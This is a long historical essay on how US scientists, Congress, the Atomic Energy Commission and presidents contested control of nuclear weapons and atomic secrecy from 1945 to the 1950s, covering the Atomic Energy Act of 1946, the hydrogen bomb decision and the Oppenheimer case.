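The objections came late. Stimson had already given Truman the opposite advice by the time Franck's committee finished its report, and the petition reached Stimson's office a week after the bombing order. The plan was less settled in 1944, but Rotblat was under orders to keep quiet and most of his colleagues wanted to finish the work first.

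Both documents also had to pass through people with a stake in the decision. Compton ran the laboratory where the dissent began, forwarded its papers to Washington with his own summaries, and sat on the panel that recommended military use. Arneson dismissed the petition partly on the grounds that the panel already represented scientists' views. But three of its four members directed project laboratories, and one of them, Oppenheimer, had used his position to keep the petition away from his staff.

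People who lose an argument inside the government can usually take it to the newspapers or to Congress, but secrecy kept the project's scientists from doing so. The Franck Report carried a notice that showing it to an unauthorised person was a crime under the Espionage Act. One copy of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) is stamped as declassified in July 1957, twelve years after the war. Once the bomb was public knowledge, many of the same scientists openly lobbied Congress over who should control atomic energy, with much more success.

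They might have had some power by refusing to work, but by July the Chicago laboratory had largely finished its part, and the people who could still have delayed the bomb were at Los Alamos. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, stresses that Groves regarded the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many critical components. In November 1946 Groves wrote to David Lilienthal, the head of the new civilian Commission, that he had cleared some people of doubtful loyalty because the project needed their knowledge, and that he now saw no reason why they could not be "eliminated". The letter resurfaced at Oppenheimer's security hearing.

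### Whether scientists should have had a say

There is a good case that the scientists should not have decided how the bomb was used. Nobody had elected them, and knowing how to build a weapon does not qualify anyone to judge how a war will end. The Scientific Panel itself wrote that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy and no special competence in political or military problems. Oppenheimer gave a similar reason for blocking the petition, although he had just signed a recommendation on how to use the bomb. The scientists also disagreed with one another, so deferring to them would have meant choosing which ones to believe.

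But Franck and his colleagues disclaimed any authority over national policy and wanted the country's highest political leaders to weigh the question, and Szilard petitioned the president to use his own powers. The argument from democracy therefore supports delivering the petition, since the people who withheld it were also unelected.

The argument also assumes that the elected official was making the decision. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (2026) summarises Wellerstein's case that Truman barely made one. Wellerstein argues that the project did not need Truman's input, that Truman let his subordinates run it, and that he probably believed Hiroshima was a military base. Wellerstein acknowledges that this is a minority view. Other historians think Truman made a real choice, or that he understood the target and deceived himself about it.

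The petition probably would not have changed Truman's mind. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms at Potsdam, and Japan did not accept them, so Truman could have thought he had met most of the petition's first request. The declaration did not fully meet it, because it left the emperor's future unclear and did not mention an atomic bomb. The petition also might not have corrected any mistaken belief Truman had about the target, because Szilard had removed the phrases about destroying Japanese cities when he softened the first draft. The Franck Report was plainer and warned of the "wholesale destruction of civilian life", but it went to Stimson, who already knew the target.

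Truman did step in once he knew what the bombs had done. On 10 August, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, Groves reported in a memo that another bomb would be ready within about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to drop it on Japan without the president's express authority. That afternoon, according to the diary of Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

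## 1945–1946: The law that put the bomb under a civilian commission

After Hiroshima the bomb was public knowledge, and Congress had to decide who would run the project in peacetime. The War Department, which was running the project, had already drafted a bill to govern it. Bush and Conant had outlined a law in July 1944, and the Interim Committee later arranged for Kenneth Royall, an army general, and William Marbury, a lawyer working for the department, to turn the outline into a draft. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the secrecy rules, records rival claims about who wrote it. Robert Patterson, who had become secretary of war, credited a Captain Davis, while Groves's chief security officer said some forty years later that he had written the first version himself in Groves's office.

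Royall and Marbury wanted experts to manage atomic energy with little political interference. Their draft bill proposed nine commissioners, four of them from the military. All nine would serve indefinitely, and the president would have only limited power to remove them. The Interim Committee revised the draft in July 1945. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced it as the May-Johnson bill on 3 October, the day Truman asked Congress for legislation.

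### The two bills

Brien McMahon, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill on 20 December. The two bills differed most in how they divided power inside the new agency and how they treated scientific information.

| Provision | May-Johnson bill | McMahon bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time | Five, full-time |
| Serving officers | Could hold the posts of administrator and deputy administrator | No exemption from the general bar on officers in civilian posts |
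| Daily control | A powerful administrator and deputy | The commissioners themselves |
| Information | Strict security rules, with up to ten years in prison for breaches | Basic science free, related technical information restricted |

The difference between part-time and full-time commissioners mattered because the wartime Military Policy Committee, which supervised Groves part-time, had depended on him for much of what it knew. The May-Johnson bill, which its drafters had modelled on the Manhattan Project, would have put part-time commissioners in a similar position. The bill also stressed that the administrator must keep the deputy fully informed, which led critics to suspect that the army would fill one post and the navy the other.

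According to Gosling, Groves thought part-time service would attract more eminent commissioners. He was probably right that few leading scientists or industrialists would give up their careers for a government salary. But commissioners with other jobs would have struggled to challenge an administrator who worked on atomic energy full time.

### The scientists go to Congress

May's committee held a single day of hearings, on 9 October. Groves, Bush and Conant defended the bill, arguing that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer, three of the four physicists who had advised Stimson to use the bomb, had some misgivings but found the bill acceptable.

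Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge did not support the May-Johnson bill. Gosling recounts that they had tolerated military control of research during the war but wanted to exchange ideas freely again in peacetime. They especially disliked the bill's penalties for security violations, ten years in prison and a fine. Gosling puts the fine at $100,000, though other accounts say $10,000.

These scientists accepted some secrecy. Szilard had begun urging physicists to withhold papers on uranium fission in February 1939, before the government took any interest. One paper that American scientists held back showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. So the scientists had evidence that secrecy could work and that they could impose it on themselves.

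They now wrote to members of Congress, testified and talked to the press. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some talked of breaking the army's security regulations to force a showdown. It described them as acting like "the world's guilty men", which suggests that remorse over the bomb drove some of the lobbying. Their aims varied. TIME reported that Harold Urey, who discovered heavy hydrogen, favoured a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons, which neither bill offered.

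The protests led May's committee to sit again on 18 October and begin revising the bill. A catalogue entry for the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945) shows that the committee sent the House a revised bill with some members' dissenting views attached. The House vote that created the Commission came only the next summer, on McMahon's bill. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says that the committee's bill "sailed through the House", but this is doubtful given the dissent and the later vote.

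In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, held up the War Department's May-Johnson bill. McMahon persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy, with himself as chairman, and according to Gosling it held daily hearings until 20 December. Truman withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill late in 1945. On 1 February 1946 he wrote to McMahon that the commissioners should all be civilians and work full-time (Truman Library, 1946). He also wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissionable materials, such as plutonium, which are used to make bombs.

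Only months earlier, many of the same people had failed to get a petition to Truman's desk. One reason they did better this time was that they no longer needed Compton or Groves to pass on their arguments. They could talk to reporters and senators directly, and newspaper readers could follow the dispute because they knew the bomb existed. The army understood that it had lost the protection of secrecy. Kenneth Nichols, who had been Groves's deputy, recalled that in 1950 he told the secretary of the air force that a project like the Manhattan Project needed secrecy to avoid interference, and that "You can only do it in time of war."

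The scientists also began their campaign against the May-Johnson bill before either chamber had voted, whereas the petition had come too late. Members of Congress had no precedents for atomic energy and no settled party positions, so they had reason to listen to the people who understood it. Some members had power of their own, since Vandenberg could delay a bill and McMahon could write another.

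It is hard to say how much the scientists contributed to the outcome, because Americans had long distrusted standing armies, Truman came to favour a civilian commission, and Vandenberg also helped stop the bill. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from Wellerstein's project The President and the Bomb, says that the scientists' movement in particular pushed the argument that the first bill gave the military too much power. That seems a fair description of their role, since they supplied an argument that politicians with votes could use.

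### Whether the army was really the issue

McMahon presented the choice as one between military and civilian control. Some historians object that the May-Johnson bill also provided for civilian control, and that the contrast was partly a campaign device. The objection has some force, since the bill did not simply leave the bomb with the army. Two civilians, Bush and Conant, had proposed the original scheme, and the National WWII Museum describes Truman's October 1945 message as support for more civilian control.

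But the bill allowed serving officers to hold the two posts with the most daily power, under commissioners who had other work. A formally civilian commission can still depend on an officer for its information, as the wartime committees had. The campaign slogan exaggerated the difference between the bills, but it was based on a real weakness in the first one.

The slogan also drew attention away from the problem of how far elected politicians could control the agency. The War Department's early draft would have protected the agency's commissioners from the president as well as from Congress, and replacing officers with civilians would not have changed that.

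### The spy scandal

McMahon's first draft distinguished "basic scientific information", which anyone could share, from "related technical information", which the government would restrict. According to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the draft's "Dissemination of Information" section called for releasing information "with the utmost liberality", within limits set by the president's foreign and domestic policies.

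On 16 February 1946, news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Canada, had defected and that the authorities had arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session with Groves, Secretary of State James Byrnes and J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. The more conservative members of Congress then toughened the bill, and its section on "Dissemination of Information" was retitled "Control of Information".

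The spying had taken place under the army's rules, which were already very strict, so the scandal was poor evidence that stricter rules were needed. It did support another worry in Congress, that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect atomic information.

The bill might have become stricter even without the scandal. In January, weeks before the news broke, a witness, W. H. Davis, told McMahon's committee that basic science and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* also reports that Congress came to see atomic weapons, power and science as largely inseparable. A law that freed one and restricted another would have needed a boundary that nobody had managed to draw. The spy scandal made it much easier to control everything instead.

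The Senate passed the bill on 1 June by voice vote, without opposition. In the House, critics charged that it would give away the secret of the bomb. Its sponsor there, Helen Gahagan Douglas, replied that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary, but that open research could preserve a lead in science. The House passed the bill on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. Both chambers agreed on a compromise text on 26 July, Truman signed it on 1 August, and it took effect on 1 January 1947.

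The scientists got their full-time civilian commissioners but lost much of what they wanted on secrecy. They had objected to the ten-year prison sentences in the May-Johnson bill. The final law allowed ten years for disclosing atomic secrets with reason to believe that this would harm the United States or help a foreign nation, and twenty years for disclosing them with the intent to do either. Anyone who intended to harm the United States could face life imprisonment or death if the jury recommended it.

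### How the Act was meant to work

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five members whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. After the first two years, members were to serve staggered five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Commission took over the bombs, all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could make it. A general manager, also appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, ran its daily business. The Act reserved one post, director of the Division of Military Application, for a serving or retired military officer.

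The president kept the main decisions about weapons. The Commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which had to be renewed at least once a year. The president also set the annual output of fissionable material and could order the Commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. The President and the Bomb points out that this transfer provision concerns who holds the weapons. The Act has no provision on their use, though people often cite it as the legal basis for the president's authority to launch a nuclear attack.

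Three committees watched or advised the Commission. The General Advisory Committee advised on scientific and technical matters and met at least four times a year. The president appointed its nine members for six-year terms. The Act required only that they come from civilian life, but in practice it was a committee of scientists. Members received $50 a day plus expenses and did not depend on the Commission for a salary, which gave them some independence. But the Commission could ignore their advice, and the Act gave them no way to take it to Congress or the public if that happened.

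The armed forces had a formal right of appeal that the scientists lacked. Vandenberg had secured an amendment creating a Military Liaison Committee of War and Navy Department representatives. The Commission had to consult the committee on whatever the committee thought related to military uses, and each body had to keep the other fully informed. If the committee objected to something the Commission did or failed to do, it could complain to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy, who could take the dispute to the president for a final decision.

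Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from one party in each group. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities, a right the seven legislators briefed in 1944 did not have. The committee could summon witnesses, demand documents and hire its own experts, and every bill mainly about atomic energy went to it.

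The new arrangement still had gaps. The Act required the Commission to keep the Joint Committee informed, but it put no such duty on the armed forces or the president. The committee could not itself veto a decision, so to stop one it had to persuade Congress to pass a law or refuse money. Congress could also allow the Commission to account for part of its spending only by certifying it, which would leave most members knowing little more about that money than they had during the war.

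Congress gave itself more time to consider peaceful uses of atomic energy than new bombs. Before the Commission could license an industrial use, the president had to send Congress a report on its likely social, economic and international effects. Congress then had to be in session for ninety days before the licence could take effect. Making more bombs required only the president's consent, with no such report or waiting period.

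### Restricted Data

The Act created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided it could safely publish. People call Restricted Data "born classified" or "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists and officials can only decide to release it, whereas ordinary military information becomes secret when an official classifies it.

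The rule applies no matter who produces the information. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a student at Princeton, designed a nuclear bomb on paper from public sources, as Boing Boing's *The U.S. law that makes thinking a crime* (2025) recounts. A new law had replaced the 1946 Act by then, but it kept the same principle and explicitly named weapon design. If Phillips combined published facts into a weapons fact that the government had not released, his conclusion could be Restricted Data even though his sources were public and no official had marked his paper as classified. In principle, he might not have been entitled to keep the paper, because he had no security clearance.

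The title of that article overstates the law, which did not forbid Phillips to work out how a bomb might function. The law restricted passing the information on, and the 1946 Act's criminal penalties for disclosing Restricted Data applied only if the person intended to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe that the disclosure would do so. The Commission could also ask a court to stop someone who was about to break the law, so the government could try to block a publication before anyone read it. When it later did so, its lawyers argued, in a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, that a writer's "original work product" could still be Restricted Data.

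The rule was less strange in 1946 than it became later, because the government owned nearly all the fissionable material and the plants that made it, so almost all atomic information originated in its own facilities. Congress also feared that a single new discovery might be dangerous before any official had time to classify it. But the Act let the Commission, which also made the bombs, decide what to release. An outside physicist might therefore need the Commission's permission to publish evidence that it was making a mistake.

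## 1947–1954: Civilian and congressional control during the hydrogen bomb decision

The Commission had run the nuclear programme for less than three years when it had to consider a weapon far more powerful than the one it had inherited. On 23 September 1949, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. On 5 October, Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, sent his colleagues a memorandum urging an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. He later told Truman that he believed this memorandum had started the debate (Strauss, 1949, *Letter to President Harry S Truman*).

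The bombs of 1945 released energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium. The Super would use a bomb of this kind to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power was what a plane or ship could carry. Nobody yet knew how to make a Super work, but the commissioners expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

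### The advice against it

The Commission put the question to the scientists on its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. The commissioners had nearly always followed the committee's advice on technical matters. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", within five years at better than even, given a concerted effort. No member endorsed that effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the United States should never build a Super, because the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. They warned that using it would mean slaughtering a vast number of civilians, and that it could become "a weapon of genocide". If the Soviet Union built one and used it, they argued, the United States could retaliate just as effectively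 with its large stock of atomic bombs.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but tied American restraint to an international pledge. They argued the pledge would not need inspectors, because a country that broke it would eventually have to test its bomb, and other countries could probably detect the test.

The advisers supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the same report, they asked the Commission to study ways of producing more fissionable material and to step up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

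Their advice split the Commission. David Lilienthal, its chairman, sent Truman the commissioners' views on 9 November in a memorandum that the State Department later published in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*. They wrote that they normally decided on new weapons themselves after consulting the Defense Department, but that this one's implications were so great that the president should decide. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed building the bomb at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to build the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. The memorandum records three commissioners against, although Time's *THE ATOM: The H-Bomb Delay* later counted two for, two against and one undecided.

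### The pressure in favour

The memorandum also warned Truman that the Joint Committee was about to act. Some of its members had just visited Berkeley and Los Alamos and wanted an immediate programme at the highest priority. Brien McMahon, who had written the law that put civilians in charge of the bomb, chaired the committee and was among the strongest advocates of the Super. According to Time's *THE ATOM: A Matter of Energy*, McMahon tracked Strauss down at a hotel in Beverly Hills to tell him that he, Strauss, was right.

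On 21 November, McMahon (1949) sent Truman a letter of about 5,000 words that answered the advisers point by point. They had called the Super uniquely terrible, yet doubted its military value. McMahon thought these claims were inconsistent, since it would take about 143 ordinary atomic bombs to devastate the 1,000 square miles that one Super might destroy. He saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. By his figures, the wartime raids on Hamburg and Tokyo had killed more people than the Hiroshima bomb. He dismissed a Soviet pledge without inspection as a "mere paper pledge" that would abandon the American position of the past three years.

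Two days later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, concluded that it would be "intolerable" if the Soviet Union had the weapon and the United States did not.

Truman had meanwhile asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. In a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to two later presidents, examined what followed. The three met only twice, because Johnson and Lilienthal quarrelled so badly at the first meeting that Acheson decided to negotiate with each separately. By 19 January 1950, Truman had told his staff that the Joint Chiefs' position made good sense. On 31 January, the three took him a recommendation to go ahead. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when they all nodded, he said there was no choice. The meeting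 lasted seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis.

Lilienthal had won one concession, a wider review of military and foreign policy that he hoped would delay the bomb. The review produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which Bundy describes as the canonical statement of unremitting cold war.

In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), the president said only that he had told the Commission to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, Truman (1950) also directed the Commission and the Defense Department to set the scale and pace of the work together, so the civilian agency had to share control of its largest new project with the military. A secret order for an all-out effort followed in March.

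### Who knew about the debate

Only officials, the Joint Committee and a small group of scientists with security clearances took part in the debate. Even senior officials lacked basic facts. George Kennan, who led long-range planning at the State Department, advised on the decision without knowing how many atomic bombs the United States had.

Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee and co-sponsor of the army's 1945 bill, made the first public disclosure of the Super on 1 November 1949, during a television programme about whether there was too much secrecy in the atomic programme. *The leak that brought the h bomb debate out of the cold* (2021) recounts that a transcription company sent the text to the Commission. According to Bundy, the press ignored the remark for nearly three weeks. TIME then reported it as "atomic gossip" going around Washington. Detailed newspaper accounts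 appeared only in mid-January, and they made Truman hurry because he wanted to decide before public debate forced him to.

Almost everyone who advised the president on the hydrogen bomb wanted the public to know more. The General Advisory Committee asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement. All five Atomic Energy commissioners thought public discussion was necessary and desirable. McMahon, who wanted the bomb built, wrote that the people of New York were "entitled to know" that a merchant ship might one day bring a Soviet hydrogen bomb into their harbour. But most of them expected the president to announce a policy, and none broke the secrecy rules to start a debate before he had chosen one.

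Secrecy hurt opponents of the Super more than it hurt supporters. The scientific advisers on the General Advisory Committee obeyed an instruction not to discuss their report, and Rabi later regretted that they had left the lobbying to the other side. They also kept their distance from Congress, agreeing at one meeting that the Joint Committee should not have their minutes because their job was to report to the Commission. Meanwhile, supporters were lobbying the Pentagon, Congress and the president's staff.

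Truman, an elected president, had overruled unelected experts after hearing their advice, which is one of the things civilian control is supposed to allow. He also had good reasons. Soviet scientists were already working towards a hydrogen bomb, and Bundy found no evidence that they hesitated. Oppenheimer and Conant never gave Acheson a solid reason to think American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint. The first American test took place in November 1952 and the first Soviet one less than a year later. Bundy thinks Truman made the right decision on the evidence he had.

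Bundy criticises Truman for seeing only two options, to race ahead or to give up the weapon unilaterally. Fermi and Rabi had come close to suggesting a third, an agreement not to test hydrogen bombs, which each side could have monitored from outside the other's territory. No official asked them to develop the idea, and Acheson may never have studied it. Stalin might well have refused, but waiting for his answer would probably have been safe. Herbert York, a physicist who later compared the two countries' tests, concluded that the United States could have matched the Soviet programme even if it had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test.

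### How the Joint Committee used its power

McMahon could press Truman so hard because the Joint Committee had powers that the seven legislators of 1944 had lacked. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) describes it as the only permanent joint committee in modern times with authority to write legislation. The committee sent each bill to both chambers with the same text, and if the House and Senate passed different versions, its members negotiated the compromise. It had about twenty staff, while the law limited most committees to ten. It also saw Restricted Data that other committees could not see.

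The Commission already had a duty to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress gave the Defense Department the same duty for matters involving atomic energy. The committee insisted on hearing about decisions before officials made them, which gave members a chance to change proposals. Most congressional committees learn of a decision afterwards. Members also used appointments to influence the Commission. In 1958, before senators on the committee would confirm John McCone as its chairman, they obtained assurances that he shared their view of how to run it.

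From 1951 the committee also used the legislative veto, a procedure that let Congress block an official action without passing a law. Before sharing secret atomic data with another country, for example, the Commission had to submit the proposal to the committee and wait thirty days while Congress was in session. Later laws applied similar rules to other decisions, including some on classification. The committee often got its way simply because officials knew it could object.

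The Supreme Court ruled legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case. The constitution requires both chambers to pass a law and present it to the president, and a veto by one chamber, or by both without the president, bypasses this procedure. Congress can still make an agency report a plan and wait before carrying it out. But to stop the plan by law, Congress now needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override the president's veto. Congress can also withhold money, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that instructions attached to spending bills could partly replace the legislative veto.

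The Joint Committee used its power mainly to demand a larger atomic programme. In a 1961 study, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal found that it was fairly passive until late 1949 and then began urging a "willing but cautious" Commission to expand its programmes. It wanted more fissionable material and more bombs whether its chairman was a Democrat, such as McMahon, or a Republican, such as Sterling Cole, who took over in 1953. Later it used its control of legislation to start projects the president opposed, and it ignored limits set by his budget officials. Green and Rosenthal judged that the country would almost certainly have invested much less in atomic energy without the committee.

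The parties did fight over how well the Commission was run. In 1949 Bourke Hickenlooper, the committee's senior Republican, accused Lilienthal of "incredible mismanagement", and the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) reported that the inquiry ended in a vote on party lines. But they disagreed about competence and security, and neither party argued for fewer weapons.

The Joint Chiefs' paper appears to have done more than the committee to persuade Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, although some admirers credited the committee with the decision. McMahon did make it politically riskier for Truman to refuse, by hinting that Congress might react badly.

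The committee was formally independent of the Commission, but its members shared the Commission's commitment to atomic energy and were often more enthusiastic. *Atomic Shield*, the official history (Hewlett and Duncan 1972), refers to a "military-Congressional alliance". When Senator Stuart Symington joined the Joint Committee in 1971, he was shocked by how much influence it was under from Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear submarine programme. Symington had already spent eighteen years on the Senate's Armed Services Committee without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. The rest of Congress depended on the Joint Committee for such information and usually followed its recommendations, so a member who wanted a smaller arsenal had little evidence to support the case.

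The case for the committee is also strong. Its members knew the secrets, had expert staff and could act before a decision was final, and few congressional committees have been so well informed. When Strauss, who chaired the Commission from 1953, tried to withhold information, arguing that he was also the president's confidential adviser, the committee fought him until he declined a second term. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission proposed that Congress consider the Joint Committee as a model for overseeing the intelligence agencies.

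Congress did not adopt the model. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the House and Senate intelligence committees already had the same right to be "fully and currently informed", so that wording alone could not explain the Joint Committee's strength. The committee had also depended on forceful members, and on presidents who were unable or unwilling to resist them. It had never had to work while different parties controlled the two chambers.

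### The Oppenheimer case

William Borden, the Joint Committee's staff director, had helped McMahon write the letter of November 1949. In November 1953, after leaving that job, he wrote to J. Edgar Hoover at the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Dwight Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information while they investigated. By then Oppenheimer had left the General Advisory Committee and was only a consultant to the Commission.

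The Commission's general manager was now Kenneth Nichols, the former deputy to Groves who had handled the Chicago petition in 1945. In December he sent Oppenheimer a letter of charges. Most concerned friends, relatives and causes linked to the Communist Party before and during the war, and the government had known much of this when it cleared him in 1947. The letter also alleged that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral and other grounds, even after Truman's decision, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

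A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. The hearing was not a criminal trial, and Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see many of the secret files that the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, used to question witnesses. Time's *National Affairs* printed part of an exchange in which Robb questioned Oppenheimer about advice he had given five years earlier. Oppenheimer said the committee's opposition to the Super had not been unqualified and permanent. Robb then asked whether he had signed a statement that the Super "should never be produced", and Oppenheimer agreed that he had.

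Rabi, testifying for Oppenheimer, told the board that officials who no longer wanted a consultant's advice could stop asking for it (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The Commission could have let Oppenheimer's contract expire at the end of June.

The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and had been discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. Gordon Gray, its chairman, and Thomas Morgan formed the majority, and Ward Evans, a chemist, dissented. Gray set aside the charge about the hydrogen bomb, but wrote that anyone advising on these matters should have a "genuine conviction" that the country needed the strongest possible offensive forces. Bundy remarks that Eisenhower would have failed that test. On 29 June, a day before the contract expired, the Commission upheld the result by four votes to one. Smyth, who had voted against the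 Super in 1949, dissented.

It is still debatable whether Oppenheimer lost his security clearance as punishment for dissent. He had lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend's approach to him on behalf of Soviet contacts, and the Commission's majority relied on that and similar evidence of his character and associations. The majority said it was not judging his advice on the hydrogen bomb. Fermi, Rabi and Conant had given much the same advice in 1949 and faced no charges.

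But they did not have a past like Oppenheimer's, which his opponents could use against him. Strauss, who had lost the argument in the Commission in 1949, now ran the agency that brought the case and voted on its outcome. The front matter of McMillan (2018), *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, describes Strauss as working with Hoover, Borden and the physicist Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the Super. The charges treated official advice as a possible security offence. This is strong evidence that Oppenheimer's dissent helped bring about the case, even if it does not explain every vote.

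Following the rules did not protect Oppenheimer, who had given his advice in secret to the agency that asked for it and had not lobbied Congress or gone to the press. The Commission could end his influence without convicting him of a crime, because nobody could advise on nuclear weapons without access to Restricted Data, and the Commission decided who had access.

Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the Commission's responsibilities, vacated the 1954 decision on the grounds that the Commission had broken its own rules.

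### Who held the bombs, and who could order their use

From 1947 the civilian Commission held the finished bombs, so the armed forces could not use any until the Commission handed them over. In 1948 the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, asked Truman to transfer the bombs to the military, and Truman refused. According to Lilienthal's diary, Truman said that the bomb was not a military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

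Civilian custody of the weapons weakened once war seemed closer. After the Korean War began in 1950, Truman let the air force store bombs at bases abroad without their nuclear cores, and in April 1951 he gave it nine complete bombs. In September 1952 he approved *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons*, under which the military would hold the weapons stationed overseas and some of those at home. Eisenhower transferred many more, and by the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. The Atomic Energy Commission gave up its last finished weapons in 1967.

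The military argued that because a Soviet attack might arrive within hours, it made little sense to store a bomb's core with one agency and the rest of it with another. Newer designs also sealed the core inside the weapon, so separating them was no longer practical. But the transfer removed a physical barrier, because an officer who wanted to use a bomb without permission had previously needed to get the core from the civilian Commission. Once the armed forces held complete weapons, the country relied mainly on officers obeying orders, until engineers began fitting some weapons with coded locks in the 1960s.

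The president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack grew out of practice, without a vote in Congress. Truman had claimed it on 10 August 1945, when he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission. A National Security Council policy of September 1948 left the decision to use atomic weapons in war to the president. In November 1950 Truman told reporters that the commander in the field would be in charge of using weapons in Korea. The White House had to issue a correction the same day, saying that only the president could authorise the use of the atomic bomb.

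*Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* called for the secretaries of state and defense and the Commission's chairman to advise the president before he decided to use the bomb. All three were civilians, but he had appointed them, and they could not overrule him.

Civilian control over the use of nuclear weapons had largely come to mean control by the president alone. This protected the public against a general who wanted to start a nuclear war, which was a serious concern at the time, but not against a president who wanted to. The Commission's custody of the bombs had never protected against that either, because the 1946 Act let the president order the Commission to hand them over. The president had less control over building weapons, because he needed money from Congress and the Joint Committee could put political pressure on him if he moved too slowly.

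Even the president's monopoly on the decision to use nuclear weapons had exceptions. By the end of the 1950s, Eisenhower had secretly authorised certain commanders to use them in an emergency if they could not reach him in time.

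## 1947–1979: What secrecy hid from the public, and how the Commission was broken up

The Commission that revoked Oppenheimer's clearance could also decide what the public learned about the Commission itself. When it took over from the army on 1 January 1947, it inherited reports on experiments in which doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium. The doctors wanted to know how much plutonium the body keeps and excretes, in order to protect the workers who handled it.

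In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, former deputy medical director of the Manhattan Project, recommended releasing one of these reports, about two patients in Chicago. He thought it revealed nothing that the rules protected. In February a Commission official overruled him. *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter in the final report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Bill Clinton appointed in 1994, quotes the official's reasons from a formerly secret document. He expected the "coldly scientific" presentation of the results to upset the public. He also thought that, without documents proving the patients had consented, the doctors and the government were open to "a devastating lawsuit".

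On 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Commission made this a general policy. His memo, quoted in The Harvard Crimson, asked that staff release no document that "refers to experiments with humans and might have adverse effect on public opinion" or lead to lawsuits.

That July, the directors of the biology and health divisions at Argonne, the successor to the Chicago laboratory, said that releasing the reports would not harm the national interest. One of the directors, J. J. Nickson, had signed the Franck Report and Szilard's petition, and had co-written the report on the Chicago injections. The Commission still refused to release the reports, because the doctors had not given the plutonium as a treatment.

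### Experiments on people

The advisory committee's fourteen members were private citizens with access to secret files. Their *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* counts nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people that the federal government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most aimed to advance medicine. More than half used radioactive tracers in doses similar to those used today. Tracers are small amounts of radioactive material that show how the body handles a substance, and these doses probably did no physical harm to adults. But some tracer studies gave children no medical benefit and raised their risk of thyroid cancer by an amount now considered unacceptable. In several other studies, patients died soon after large doses. The committee could examine only sample cases, because for most experiments it found only fragments of data and could not identify the subjects.

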